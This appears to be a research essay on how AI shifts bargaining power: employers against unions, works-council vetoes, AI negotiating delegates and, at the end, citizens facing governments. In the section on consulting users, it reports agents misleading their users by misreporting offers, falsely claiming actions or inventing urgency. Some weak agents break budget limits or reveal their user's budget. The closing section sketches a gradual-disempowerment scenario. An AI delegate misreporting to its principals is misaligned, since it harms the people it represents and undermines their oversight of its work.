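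Low adoption is weaker evidence of leverage than the TUC suggests, because adoption figures don't distinguish firms that have tried AI and failed from firms that could use it but haven't yet. A firm that has failed can't credibly threaten to run without its staff, while one that could use AI may already be paying lower wages because it has that option, as in Leduc and Liu's model. The TUC also represents workers and has an interest in encouraging them to bargain, though its view that their leverage may be temporary is consistent with Mohseni's argument for getting commitments early.

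Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue more generally in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that AI can strengthen workers. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable, and they distinguish five kinds of technological change. Only creating new tasks that require new expertise is unambiguously pro-worker. The other four are automation, tools that let less skilled people do expert work, improvements that make labour more productive, and improvements that make capital more productive.

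They illustrate the difference with two imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance. One uses a camera and microphone to guide an untrained person through each repair. The other helps a trained mechanic diagnose faults, choose tests and complete the paperwork. An airline needs people to do the repairs with either tool, but with the first it can hire almost anyone. Others can then undercut its certified mechanics, who lose their leverage even though no machine does their job. The second tool increases output without giving the airline anyone else to hire.

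Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to work better as a collaborator than as a replacement in many jobs. A replacement must be almost flawless, whereas an assistant can be useful while making mistakes that an expert will catch. This is a good reason to doubt that employers will soon automate teaching or nursing. But an employer may tolerate far more errors during a three-week strike than it would in the long run, so AI could weaken strikes even in jobs that it can't permanently take over.

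Employers may also choose tools that replace workers when tools that help them would produce more. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that leading firms expect higher returns from automating expertise than from extending it, and bargaining gives employers another reason to prefer automation. Suppose the employer in the example can buy a tool that helps workers produce 140 but is useless without them. The workers would receive 80 and the employer 60. A tool that adds nothing to normal output but could earn the employer 60 during a strike would give the employer 70, so the employer would choose the second tool if both cost the same.

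Both sides could do better by making a deal before the purchase. If the employer bought the more productive tool and the workers agreed to take 65, instead of the 30 they would otherwise receive, the employer would keep 75. But once the employer had bought the tool, the workers could hold out for 80. The employer would therefore need a binding promise from the workers, just as workers need one from an employer whose AI is improving.

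## What a veto protects and how it can be bypassed

A workforce with a veto over a plan can block it by refusing consent, without having to strike. But a refusal only preserves the status quo, so a veto is worth little to a group that is already badly off. An employer may also be able to change the status quo without asking, by deploying an AI system that the veto doesn't cover.

### A proposer and a veto-holder

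*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses votes in which one party makes an offer and everyone else can only accept or refuse it. Its examples come from American local government. A school board proposes a budget, and if residents vote it down, spending returns to a level set by law, which may be zero. The board can therefore propose the largest budget that a majority prefers to the legal fallback, rather than the budget the typical resident wants.

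A worse fallback lets the proposer ask for more. In another of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one. If the old bridge is bad enough, they approve a plan even though they would all prefer a cheaper bridge.

The same reasoning applies to a single veto-holder. Suppose a scale measures how much routine work AI takes off an office's staff, from 0 for none to 10 for nearly all of it. The staff want 3, which would spare them the most tedious tasks, and the employer wants 10. The office is now at 0, and any system that takes over staff work needs the staff's consent. The staff care only about how far the result is from 3. Since 6 is as far from 3 as 0 is, they will accept anything up to 6, so the employer offers 6.

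Suppose the employer first puts an AI chatbot on its website. The chatbot takes over nobody's work, so it needs no consent, but it passes on so many muddled enquiries that the staff have more routine work. This moves the status quo to −3, which is 6 away from what the staff want. They will now accept anything up to 9, so the employer offers 9 and they agree. The outcome is 6 away from what they want instead of 3, although they still have their veto.

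If the status quo is below 3, the employer's offer is:

offer = 6 − status quo, up to a maximum of 10

The maximum applies because the employer doesn't want to go beyond 10.

| Status quo | Result | Distance from what the staff want |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 10 | 7 |
| −3 | 9 | 6 |
| 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |

In the last row, the employer has reached 5 without needing the staff's consent. The staff would like less AI, but they can only refuse offers, and the employer has no reason to make one.

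The staff do better with a status quo of 2 than with one of 0, so they gain if the employer may introduce a little AI without asking them, because a refusal then leaves them closer to what they want. Romer and Rosenthal found that a large majority of voters may likewise be better off if the proposer can impose some tax without their approval, since the proposer can no longer threaten them with no public service at all.

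### What the result depends on

The employer in this example makes a single offer, knows exactly what the staff will accept, and gets their consent even when they are indifferent. The employer gains from the chatbot only because the staff can't make proposals of their own. If the two sides instead bargained by Nash's rule with equal weights, they would settle at 3 whether the status quo was 0 or −3, because the chatbot moves the status quo 3 units further from what each side wants and so gives neither an advantage.

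Knowing the staff's limit also helps the employer. Suppose the status quo is 0 and the employer knows only that the limit is between 4 and 8, with every level equally likely. An offer of 6 would fail half the time, so the employer does best to offer 4, which the staff are certain to accept. Repeated dealings could also help the staff, who might refuse 9 once to discourage similar offers later. Romer and Rosenthal's *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979) extends their analysis to uncertain turnout and sequences of elections.

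In the 1978 model, the law generally sets the status quo and the proposer can't change it. Deploying the chatbot lets the employer change it, but only if the staff believe the chatbot will stay after they refuse. The employer is also worse off at −3 than at 0, so it might remove the chatbot if the staff refused. The tactic is most effective when the first deployment is profitable for some other reason, such as attracting customers. An employer may also deploy the chatbot without intending it as a tactic.

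### Deployments outside the veto's scope

In Germany, employees can elect a works council, whose agreement the employer needs on certain matters. On 16 January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court decided whether these matters included the use of ChatGPT through private accounts. The employer was a global manufacturer of medical technology. According to Fingerle and Schubert (2024), it allowed staff to use ChatGPT and similar tools for work at their own expense. Elert and Schepp explain in *Kein Mitbestimmungsrecht des Betriebsrates bei der Einführung von KI?* that it published guidelines on its intranet without involving the works council. The council asked for a temporary injunction against the guidelines and the use of the tools.

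The court refused, finding that none of the council's rights over workplace conduct, monitoring technology and health protection applied, according to Employment Law Worldview, a legal blog. Bird & Bird, a law firm, explains that the court saw no risk of surveillance because employees used the tool voluntarily and only through a web browser.

The outcome depended heavily on who provided the accounts. If the company had supplied the accounts and could read what employees typed, the council would have had a much better claim under the rule on monitoring, even with the same people using the same tool for the same work.

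This doesn't show that the employer set out to bypass the council. Private accounts also save a company licence fees, and an employer with no access to them can't use them to watch its staff. On surveillance, the council lost no protection the law was meant to provide. The ruling has limited weight as a precedent. Schulke and Papke, in *Does the Works Council Have a Say When Employees Use ChatGPT?*, call it the first decision on the question, and the court made it in proceedings for interim relief.

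The council could still lose influence later if voluntary use of AI changed the job. Suppose half the employees write reports twice as fast with ChatGPT, and managers then raise everyone's targets. Colleagues who would rather not use it now have little choice, although the employer never required it. The council might have a say over the new targets, but by then people would have organized their work around the tool.

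### Consent after deployment

An employer can also deploy a system that does need consent and ask for it afterwards. Suppose the employer in the example goes straight from 0 to 8. The staff are then 5 away from what they want, and going back would put them 3 away. If they could go back without losing anything, they would insist on it. But they may have lost their old files by then, or the colleagues who knew the old procedures may have left. If those losses are as bad for them as 2 units of distance, they gain nothing by refusing, so they will accept a level of AI that they would have blocked beforehand.

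More generally, if going back would make the staff worse off by c, the highest level they will accept rises from 6 to 6 + c. A loss of 3 therefore has the same effect as moving the status quo to −3. Only losses to the staff count. Even heavy spending by the employer on the system doesn't make refusal worse for the staff unless it puts their pay or jobs at risk.

Reporters at the Centre Daily Times, a Pennsylvania newspaper owned by McClatchy, sought bargaining rights when an AI tool was already in use. Straight Arrow's *A major newspaper chain is pivoting to AI-created articles* (2026) describes the tool, which uses Anthropic's chatbot Claude to rewrite articles at different lengths for different audiences. In February the newspaper began putting its reporters' names on the AI versions. In May all seven reporters asked McClatchy to recognise their union and named control over their bylines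 as a priority.

The reporters had no bargaining rights when the tool arrived, so McClatchy didn't bypass any. But if they win such rights, their negotiations will start with the tool already in use. This may not matter much for bylines, since a reporter can easily remove a name from an article. It would matter more if the newspaper had already reorganised its work around the tool and cut jobs.

### The Politico arbitration

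Journalists at Politico, an American political news company, had rights over AI before their employer introduced it. Their union, the PEN Guild, ratified its first contract in 2024. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the contract requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

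The dispute concerned two tools. One published live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on Politico's home page without human editing. The other, Capitol AI Report-Builder, wrote 500-word reports for paying subscribers and cited the journalists' articles. Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* reports that a Politico editor claimed AI output isn't held to journalists' ethical standards. If the arbitrator had accepted that argument, the company could have avoided part of the contract by having software do the writing.

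On 26 November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract with both tools by giving no notice, not bargaining and publishing their output without human oversight. He also found factual errors in both tools' output. After months of negotiation over a remedy, the company agreed to shut down the report tool and not to revive the live summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026). This account comes mainly from the winning side, but *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) quotes Politico's management as saying it respected the decision and would honour its commitments.

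The journalists' formal right worked, since both tools would probably have stayed available without it, but it worked slowly. The union filed its first grievances in August 2024, 15 months before the ruling, and the convention was long over by the time Politico agreed not to revive the live summaries. The right is also weaker than a veto. The notice clause, as the union describes it, would not have stopped Politico from going ahead if the company had given notice and bargained in good faith without reaching a deal, though the rule on human oversight would still have applied.

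Politico could also switch the tools off fairly easily, because it still had the journalists whose reporting they summarised and didn't need to rebuild a department. The case therefore doesn't show whether a similar right would work against a system that had already replaced the people who did the work.

### When a veto blocks useful change

A veto also gives a group power over people who have no say in the decision. Suppose the office is at 3, exactly what the staff want, but the employer and the office's 5,000 clients would be better off at 7. The staff can refuse every offer, which keeps the clients waiting longer than they need to. The veto then protects a minority at the expense of the majority, and an employer that bypasses it may make most people better off.

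In the Hamburg case, the works council asked the court to stop all employees from using ChatGPT, including those who had chosen it and were paying for it themselves. A successful veto would have protected the council's influence but hurt some of the workers it represents.

Delay can also do harm. Politico's chief executive and editor-in-chief wrote in their statement on the arbitration that "we must adapt quickly" as AI products change how people find news. Sixty days is a long time in that market, especially if every substantial update counts as a new tool.

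These are good reasons not to give any group an absolute veto over every use of AI. Such a veto might not benefit its holders either, as the comparison between a status quo of 0 and one of 2 shows. These objections are weaker against a right to notice and bargaining, which delays a deployment without blocking it. The law can also prevent deadlock by providing a tie-breaker. In Germany, if an employer and a works council can't agree on a matter that needs the council's consent, a conciliation board decides.

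Groups with a veto may also agree to change in return for something else. The staff at 3 might accept 7 if the employer guaranteed their wages and they valued the guarantee more than the 4 units they gave up. Ramamurti writes in *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI* that labour groups in Norway have supported automation in exchange for guarantees about training, wages or moves to new jobs. He gives no figures, so we can't tell from his account how often vetoes still block useful systems.

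### Remedies

Consultation before deployment lets a group object while it can still go back without losing anything. *Strike while AI is hot*, an article from the British think tank IPPR, proposes legally requiring employers to disclose their use of AI and to consult, or even negotiate with, their workforce before introducing it. Ramamurti suggests a similar duty to consult for the United States, modelled on German works councils.

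Consultation alone leaves the decision with the employer, and it can weaken a group that has a veto. The employer offered the staff 4 when it was unsure of their limit, but it will offer 6 if they reveal during a consultation that they would tolerate 6. The staff's representatives would do better to describe the arrangement they want than the worst one they would accept.

A duty to restore the earlier state removes the advantage of deploying first and asking later. It does so fully only if the employer must pay all the costs of going back, including those that would otherwise fall on the staff. American workers have won such a remedy in a dispute that didn't involve AI. Editor & Publisher's *Post-Gazette union-busters hit dead end at Supreme Court* reports that in October 2026 the Court declined to hear the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's appeal against a ruling that it must repay its journalists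 for pay cuts, higher health care costs and other changes it had imposed. Such an order can make up for lost pay, but it can't easily reassemble a team whose members have found other jobs. Suspending the deployment until the dispute ends, as the Hamburg council requested, would avoid that problem, though it would also delay useful tools when the objection turned out to be wrong.

Requiring the group to renew its consent every year could weaken its protection. Romer and Rosenthal warned that making government agencies justify their entire budgets from zero might increase the agencies' power, because legislators would not dare to let an essential service lapse. Likewise, if a hospital can no longer run without its AI system, nurses who vote against renewal risk a breakdown in care. The hospital could then attach worse terms to the renewal and still expect the nurses to approve it. A rule that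 restored a workable earlier arrangement after a no vote would reduce this pressure.

Rights defined by a system's effects are harder to get around than rights that depend on the type of tool or who supplies it. The notice clause in the Politico contract is limited to AI, but it covers any AI tool that materially affects job duties or could lead to layoffs. The workforce members of the seven-seat council had a veto over dismissals, but it didn't stop the organisation from leaving vacancies open. A similar clause would help them by extending their veto to any plan to reduce the number of posts through software.

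Such a clause doesn't have to mention AI. General rules on working conditions can cover a new technology if its effects fall within them. Zöllner (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb*, discusses why Germany's works council law contains rules on AI while the federal law on staff representation in public offices does not. Some observers want the legislature to add such rules, but Zöllner questions whether their absence means that public employees have weaker rights.

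Nobody can be sure of a tool's effects in advance. The employer makes the first judgment about whether a tool will materially change anyone's job, and it has a reason to say no. A duty to disclose every significant AI system, including those the employer considers harmless, would let the workforce challenge that judgment before deployment. The clause could also apply later if workloads or staffing changed by more than an agreed amount. This would cover the Hamburg employees if managers raised their targets, without stopping anyone from trying ChatGPT in the meantime.

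Most American workers have no contract that could contain such a clause. Ramamurti notes that only 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to a union, and that unions are especially rare in the sectors most exposed to AI. About one in six journalists at American news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, according to a survey cited by the Columbia Journalism Review. Ramamurti therefore suggests bargaining over AI across whole industries. His model is California's Fast Food Council, where worker and employer representatives set binding standards for pay, safety and working conditions. If workers on a similar council could propose their own plans for AI, employers would no longer be the only ones making proposals. In the office example, the ability to make counter-offers on equal terms would move the result from 6 (or 9 after the chatbot) back to the 3 that the staff wanted.

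## AI delegates and unequal terms in negotiation

The right to make proposals gives a group less influence when the other side has a better negotiator. Suppose the workers and the employer in the bargaining example each send an AI delegate to settle pay. The workers still have a fallback of 20, and an agreement still creates gains of 80. If the delegates are equally good and split the gains evenly, the workers receive 60. If the employer's delegate is good enough to win 60 percent of the gains, the workers receive 52. Their bargaining weight falls from 0.5 to 0.4, even though their union took part in the talks, its delegate accepted the deal, and their fallback stayed the same.

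An AI delegate can cost its side money by negotiating less well than the delegate it faces, a problem that a better model would solve. The other parties may also offer it less because it is an AI, however well it negotiates, and a better model might not change that.

### Stronger and weaker models

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which 69 of the company's employees traded personal belongings through AI agents for a week in December 2025. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku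 4.5, the company's smallest model. The participants didn't know the runs differed in this way.

In the mixed runs, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than those represented by Haiku. Across all four runs, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so moving the better model from the buyer's side to the seller's raised the price by about a quarter of that average. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

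Participants rated deals by Opus and Haiku as almost equally fair, with averages of 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale whose midpoint meant fair to both sides. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on prices. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. Chance could easily produce that split, but the sample is too small to show that people noticed nothing. Participants could also compare the results of all four runs before ranking them. Real negotiators lack that advantage, and someone who sees only one price can't know what a better agent would have obtained.

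Anthropic tested its own models on volunteers from its own staff, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its stronger model is worth having. But researchers elsewhere had already found a similar gap. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba bargain with one another over electronics, vehicles and real estate. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, the buyer's agent had a budget, and both knew the retail price. When both sides used DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, the average price was about $1.42 million (the sample included buildings). Buyers with weaker models paid 1 to 2 percent more, and sellers with weaker models received 7 to 14 percent less.

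Two percent of that average price is about $28,000, so even the smaller gap would matter to someone buying a house. For sellers, the 14 percent is a fall in the sale price. Their wholesale cost stays the same, so their profit falls by a larger percentage.

Some weak agents also ignored their instructions. The smallest Qwen model in the main comparison went over its buyer's budget in about 12 percent of cases, compared with less than 1 percent for the most careful model. Other agents revealed the buyer's budget when the seller asked, and some then paid more than the retail price.

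### Whether newer models close the gap

Tests from 2026 suggest that better models make fewer disastrous deals but still end up with unequal terms. The earlier study could not show whether the gap would close as cheap models improved, because its weakest negotiator, GPT-3.5, was already old in 2025.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine newer models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each negotiation, a buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. Negotiations between models in the weakest tier produced a contract that lost money for one side 19.2 percent of the time. The rate was 0.6 percent for the middle tier and zero for the strongest.

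In Liang and Xu's results, stronger models usually took a larger share of the gains than weaker models from the same company. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer against a GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9 to 35.2 percent. Across companies, however, general ability was a poor predictor of a model's share. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept only 27 percent of the gains when it sold to other companies' top models, while Google's strongest model kept 48 percent. A group that pays for a highly capable delegate may therefore still get a poor negotiator.

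*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) found large differences between 18 recent models that ran a simulated online business and negotiated with suppliers. A buyer who accepted each supplier's opening quote would have kept half of the bargaining range. Kimi K2.6 kept 60 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81 percent. Only 73 of 12,060 concluded negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal, so the rate of agreement was almost no help in judging which models had negotiated well.

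*TERMS-Bench* (2026) found a wider gap between strong and weak models when it replaced invented prices with figures based on Amazon's price histories. The range of prices acceptable to both sides became very narrow, and the strong models seemed to make better use of what they knew about the product. Even so, none of the eleven models tested on these products agreed to a deal when no price could satisfy both sides.

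### What the represented group can change

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively may not make up for a weak model. In Project Deal, people who gave this instruction didn't sell significantly more goods or buy more cheaply. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices.

Telling an agent how long it could hold out had a much larger effect in Liang and Xu's experiment. Each agent's instructions stated how much each side would lose by waiting, and these figures explained 90 percent of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced. A union could therefore gain by telling its delegate to bargain as if the workers could hold out for months. However, both agents in the experiment knew and accepted each other's stated patience. An employer that knows the size of the strike fund may not believe the union's delegate.

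People who spend more time guiding their AI delegate can also get better terms. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations in which both sides used the same model. In half of them, one side's agent could consult its user. That side earned 13.7 percent more on average than when its agent had only written instructions. Users who answered every question with a phrase like "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing, and those who gave detailed guidance only at the start got about half of the benefit. A language model played the users, so the experiment doesn't show how much real people would gain.

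The agents also misled these users in 14.3 percent of games, by misreporting the negotiation, claiming to have done something they hadn't, or inventing a reason to hurry. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48. A union committee that approves every step may therefore approve terms that its delegate has misreported.

### The penalty for being seen as AI

A good AI delegate can still do badly if the other parties treat it worse than they would treat a person. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, tested this with 2,234 participants and no AI. Groups of three divided 12 points in each of ten rounds, and any two players could finalise a division without the third. Each point was worth about 25 pence at the start of a round and lost value steadily, reaching zero after two minutes. One randomly chosen round determined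 each player's bonus.

Every player was a person, but the screen showed each opponent as "Human" or "AI". The researchers assigned these labels regardless of who the players were and kept them fixed for all ten rounds. Nobody knew their own label, so players labelled AI had the same abilities and incentives as the others. The design therefore isolates the effect of the label from anything a real AI system might do differently.

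In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned 72.5 pence per round, about 18 percent less than the 87.9 pence earned by players labelled human.

| In groups with both labels | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Share of rounds in which the player joined the final agreement | 88.2 percent | 83.5 percent |
| Average earnings in those rounds | £0.996 | £0.873 |

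Players labelled AI earned 15 pence less than the others, both because they were left out of agreements and because they got worse terms in the ones they joined. If they had joined as many agreements as the others, they would have earned about 4 pence more, or 29 percent of the gap, assuming the extra agreements were on terms halfway between the two groups'. The other 71 percent came from worse terms.

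The difference already appeared in the opening offers. Players labelled human who faced one opponent of each kind first offered 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the AI. Players who were labelled AI without knowing it made similar offers of 3.2 and 2.6. The earnings gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds, although players had plenty of time to learn how their partners behaved.

Players labelled AI earned less even when all three players agreed, by 11.7 pence after adjusting for the mix of labels and the round. Godazgar and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. But the result makes sense under the rules, because the other two players could always finalise a deal on their own, which gave a player with a poor offer good reason to accept it rather than get nothing. Someone who counted only votes or signatures would have found full participation and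 consent.

Half of the groups with AI labels read that the AI players were independent agents, and the other half read that a person might have delegated decisions to the AI. The gap was 16.0 pence for independent agents and 14.8 pence for delegates. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest difference between the two, but they give little reason to hope that people will treat a delegate well for the sake of the person it represents.

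Exclusion can also account for most of such a gap. Godazgar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the same bargaining structure, in which women earned less than men mainly because other players left them out of agreements. An organisation that wants to detect unequal treatment therefore has to record who joined each agreement and what each party received.

The experiment used American online participants who could communicate only by proposing and accepting divisions. A real delegate could argue its case, which might reduce the penalty or annoy people and increase it. About 9 percent of participants later said they had doubted whether the AI players were really AI, so the effect might be somewhat larger among people who fully believed the label.

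### Real AI in groups of three

The label penalty would matter less if AI delegates bargained well enough to offset it. If the figures carried over to other negotiations, a delegate would need to earn about 21 percent more than the person it represents to break even. Two experiments with real AI systems give some idea of whether this is realistic. Both used a game in which three players trade coloured chips that each values differently. A player proposes a swap, and if both of the others accept, one of them is chosen at random to make the trade.

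Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared 216 people with language models and custom-written programs in a bargaining game. In the medium-difficulty version, groups of people achieved 59 percent of the highest possible total gain, and groups of GPT-4o, the better language model, achieved 62 percent. The custom programs reached up to 80 percent across the game's versions by making self-interested proposals that other players often rejected.

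The people and the language models earned similar totals in different ways. People proposed swaps that looked fair, but these were rejected more often than the models' proposals, which asked for little and left a lot for the other side. In a group of identical models, this generosity is harmless because whatever one model gives up, another gains. It could leave a delegate worse off against a tougher bargainer, but Qian and colleagues never put people and AI in the same group. The models they used date from 2024.

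Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) did mix them in *Choose Your Agent*. Each of their 243 participants played three games, with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash in each. An adviser suggested a move that the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't stop it. Players could also ignore the AI in any turn.

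Access to the delegate raised each player's gains by about 16 percent compared with groups that had no AI. The adviser and the coach made little difference, apparently because players often ignored or weakened their suggestions. But the delegate's benefit wasn't statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The groups without AI also came from an earlier study, so the two sets of players may have differed in other ways.

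Players who never used the delegate to make proposals did at least as well as those who did, achieving 0.218 of the highest possible group gain compared with 0.201. Players in the groups without AI achieved 0.179. Zhu, Thain and colleagues suggest that the delegate's good proposals helped everyone, though they also warn that the better bargainers may have chosen to play for themselves. Either way, the delegate didn't benefit its users at the others' expense. A delegate that finds trades people overlook can help the other negotiators as much as its user.

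The researchers also hid from players whether their opponents were using AI, so the 16 percent gain doesn't include any penalty for being seen as AI. If both estimates applied to the same negotiation, the penalty would cancel the gain, but the games differ too much for this to be more than a rough comparison.

When asked which they would use in future, 44 percent of participants chose the adviser and 19 percent chose the delegate. Many said they wanted to stay in control.

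### From prices to collective decisions

Most of the evidence on stronger and weaker models comes from experiments in which one buyer and one seller haggle over a price. These experiments measure bargaining skill well because every dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses. They apply most directly to collective decisions that two parties settle, such as a pay deal between one union and one employer. Even then, the comparison is imperfect, because a buyer who dislikes a price can often find another seller, while a hospital's nurses can't easily bargain with a different hospital.

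None of these experiments tests real AI delegates of unequal quality in a decision that binds people who voted against it. In the bicycle sale, no majority can decide for everyone. In the chip game, a trade needs the consent of both traders and doesn't bind the third player. In the experiment on AI labels, two players could leave out the third, but no AI took part. On the seven-seat council, a majority can decide for everyone, and the workforce members need one ally to form one. A skilled delegate for one of the other four members might make a deal with the remaining three, which would leave the workforce with no terms to negotiate.

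A delegate for a group also has to know what the group wants. In Project Deal, each agent represented one person, whom Claude had interviewed for less than ten minutes. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. A union's members may disagree about whether to trade pay for job security, and their delegate could win excellent job security in exchange for a pay concession that half of them never wanted to make.

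### Help for people who negotiate badly

Comparing a weak delegate with a strong one leaves out people who now have no help. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly wealthy people now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. An agent could compare offers, challenge an unfair charge or find other people with the same complaint. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, expect similar benefits if good agents are widely available. They take from Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* the idea that agents could make coordination easy enough for new kinds of social bargaining.

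*E-Commerce Bench* offers some support for this argument. Even the weakest model at negotiating kept 60 percent of the bargaining range, compared with 50 percent for a buyer who accepted every opening quote. Many people accept the first offer, so a mediocre agent might still save them money. They may also care more about saving time than money. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, describes users as weighing the quality of decisions against the effort they avoid.

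The benefit of an AI delegate shrinks if the other side gets a better one. Suppose the workers negotiate badly on their own and win only 30 percent of the gains, which gives them pay of 44. A basic delegate raises their share to 45 percent and their pay to 56. The employer then buys a stronger delegate, which cuts the workers' share to 35 percent and their pay to 48. They still earn 4 more than they did before either side had a delegate, but they've lost two thirds of the increase their own delegate won them.

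### A guaranteed minimum

Sharp and colleagues discuss a proposal they call "universal basic agency". Everyone would be entitled to an AI agent good enough to be useful, even if some people could afford more powerful agents or more of them. A government could provide the agent itself or subsidise private ones. Sharp and colleagues warn that relying on a single provider could lock people in and weaken competition. They leave open how good the agent would have to be.

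Liang and Xu found that moving from the weakest tier of models to the middle one cut the rate of loss-making contracts from 19.2 to 0.6 percent. This suggests that guaranteeing everyone at least a middle-tier model would protect people from most of the worst deals. It wouldn't give them equal terms, and the gap would widen whenever better-off parties upgraded. To prevent that, the minimum standard would have to rise with the best agents in use, which would make it expensive.

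Requiring both sides to use equally capable agents may not make the terms fair, because Liang and Xu also found that top models from different companies took very different shares. A test of general ability would not have predicted these differences. A better test would have both sides' agents play each role in the same practice negotiation. Anthropic could measure the disadvantage of Haiku's users only because it ran the same market several times with different models. A labour ministry could run similar tests before a union and an employer used AI delegates, and tell both sides about any large gap. Sharp and colleagues likewise suggest tracking how free and premium agents perform on standard tasks.

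The number of agents matters as well as their quality. An employer with hundreds of agents could work out the cost of every possible combination of pay, hours and staffing overnight, while a union with one good agent could examine only a few. Agents also need access, and Pattison and colleagues point out that online platforms can block or slow down agents acting for users, often secretly. They propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authorised agent. The equivalent in a collective negotiation would be a right to send an AI delegate and give it the same documents that the other side's negotiators have.

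A better agent wouldn't remove the penalty for being seen as AI, and that penalty could fall mainly on the people a guaranteed minimum is meant to help. Rich organisations may keep sending human negotiators while poorer groups rely on a free agent. In the experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, the gap was 22.3 pence when one player labelled AI faced two labelled human, and 11.7 pence when most of the group carried the AI label. The first group to depend on an AI delegate might therefore lose the most from the label. It could avoid the label by having a person speak and using the AI only for advice, as most people seem to prefer. But Zhu, Thain and colleagues found no clear gain from an AI adviser, partly because people often changed or ignored its advice.

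## Whether citizens keep influence when their labour is needed less

Even an excellent AI delegate can't win much for a group from a party that needs nothing from that group. A union may face this problem with one employer. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) argues that whole populations could face it with their own governments, while elections continue as before.

### How dependence gives people influence

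Citizens influence their government deliberately when they vote. They also have influence because the government needs them to earn taxable income, run its offices and serve in its army, and needs most of them to obey the law voluntarily. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this need made states more inclusive and responsive. It constrains dictators too, because even a totalitarian state relies on police and soldiers who might refuse an order.

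AI could reduce all of these needs at once. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could outperform people at nearly all mental work, so taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages. Surveillance software and autonomous weapons could take over much of the work of police and soldiers.

Suppose a government raises 100 a year, including 80 from taxes on wages. A general strike that stops half of all work costs the government 40 percent of its revenue. Years later, the government raises 400, of which only 40 comes from taxes on wages. The same strike now costs it 5 percent of its revenue, although nobody has lost the right to strike or vote. Citizens have lost leverage, as workers do when their employer can run the business without them.

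The claim that this leverage matters at least as much as the ballot is the most contestable step. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that it may matter more, but they point out that nobody has seen a modern society without it. If they are right, elections could continue while governments respond less to voters. Politicians would still make the formal decisions, increasingly on the advice of AI systems, and would have less to fear from protests.

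### Growing richer while losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a future in which people stay prosperous or get richer but have less and less say in what happens. Consumer spending now accounts for about 70 percent of American output. If the economy grew tenfold while consumer spending doubled, people could buy twice as much, but their spending would direct only 14 percent of output. Most of the rest might go to building and running AI systems.

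The political version could also look like a success. Crime and petty corruption might fall and public services improve while citizens became less able to change what the government does. In Barry's terms, they would be lucky but not decisive. The government's approval ratings might therefore rise while its citizens lost influence.

A smaller share of a larger economy is a loss for consumers when they and AI companies want the same things, such as land, electricity or a politician's attention. Otherwise, the consumers in the example may not care how AI companies spend the other 86 percent, because they can buy more than before. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could eventually outbid people for basic resources, leaving people unable to meet their needs in a rich economy. They call this absolute disempowerment. People who had already lost their political influence would find it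 hard to prevent.

### The vote as a response to unrest

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed a theory of why elites share power. An elite that fears a revolution can promise the poor a larger share of national income, but the poor know that it may break its promise once the danger has passed. Extending the vote makes the promise credible because the poor can then defend their gains at elections.

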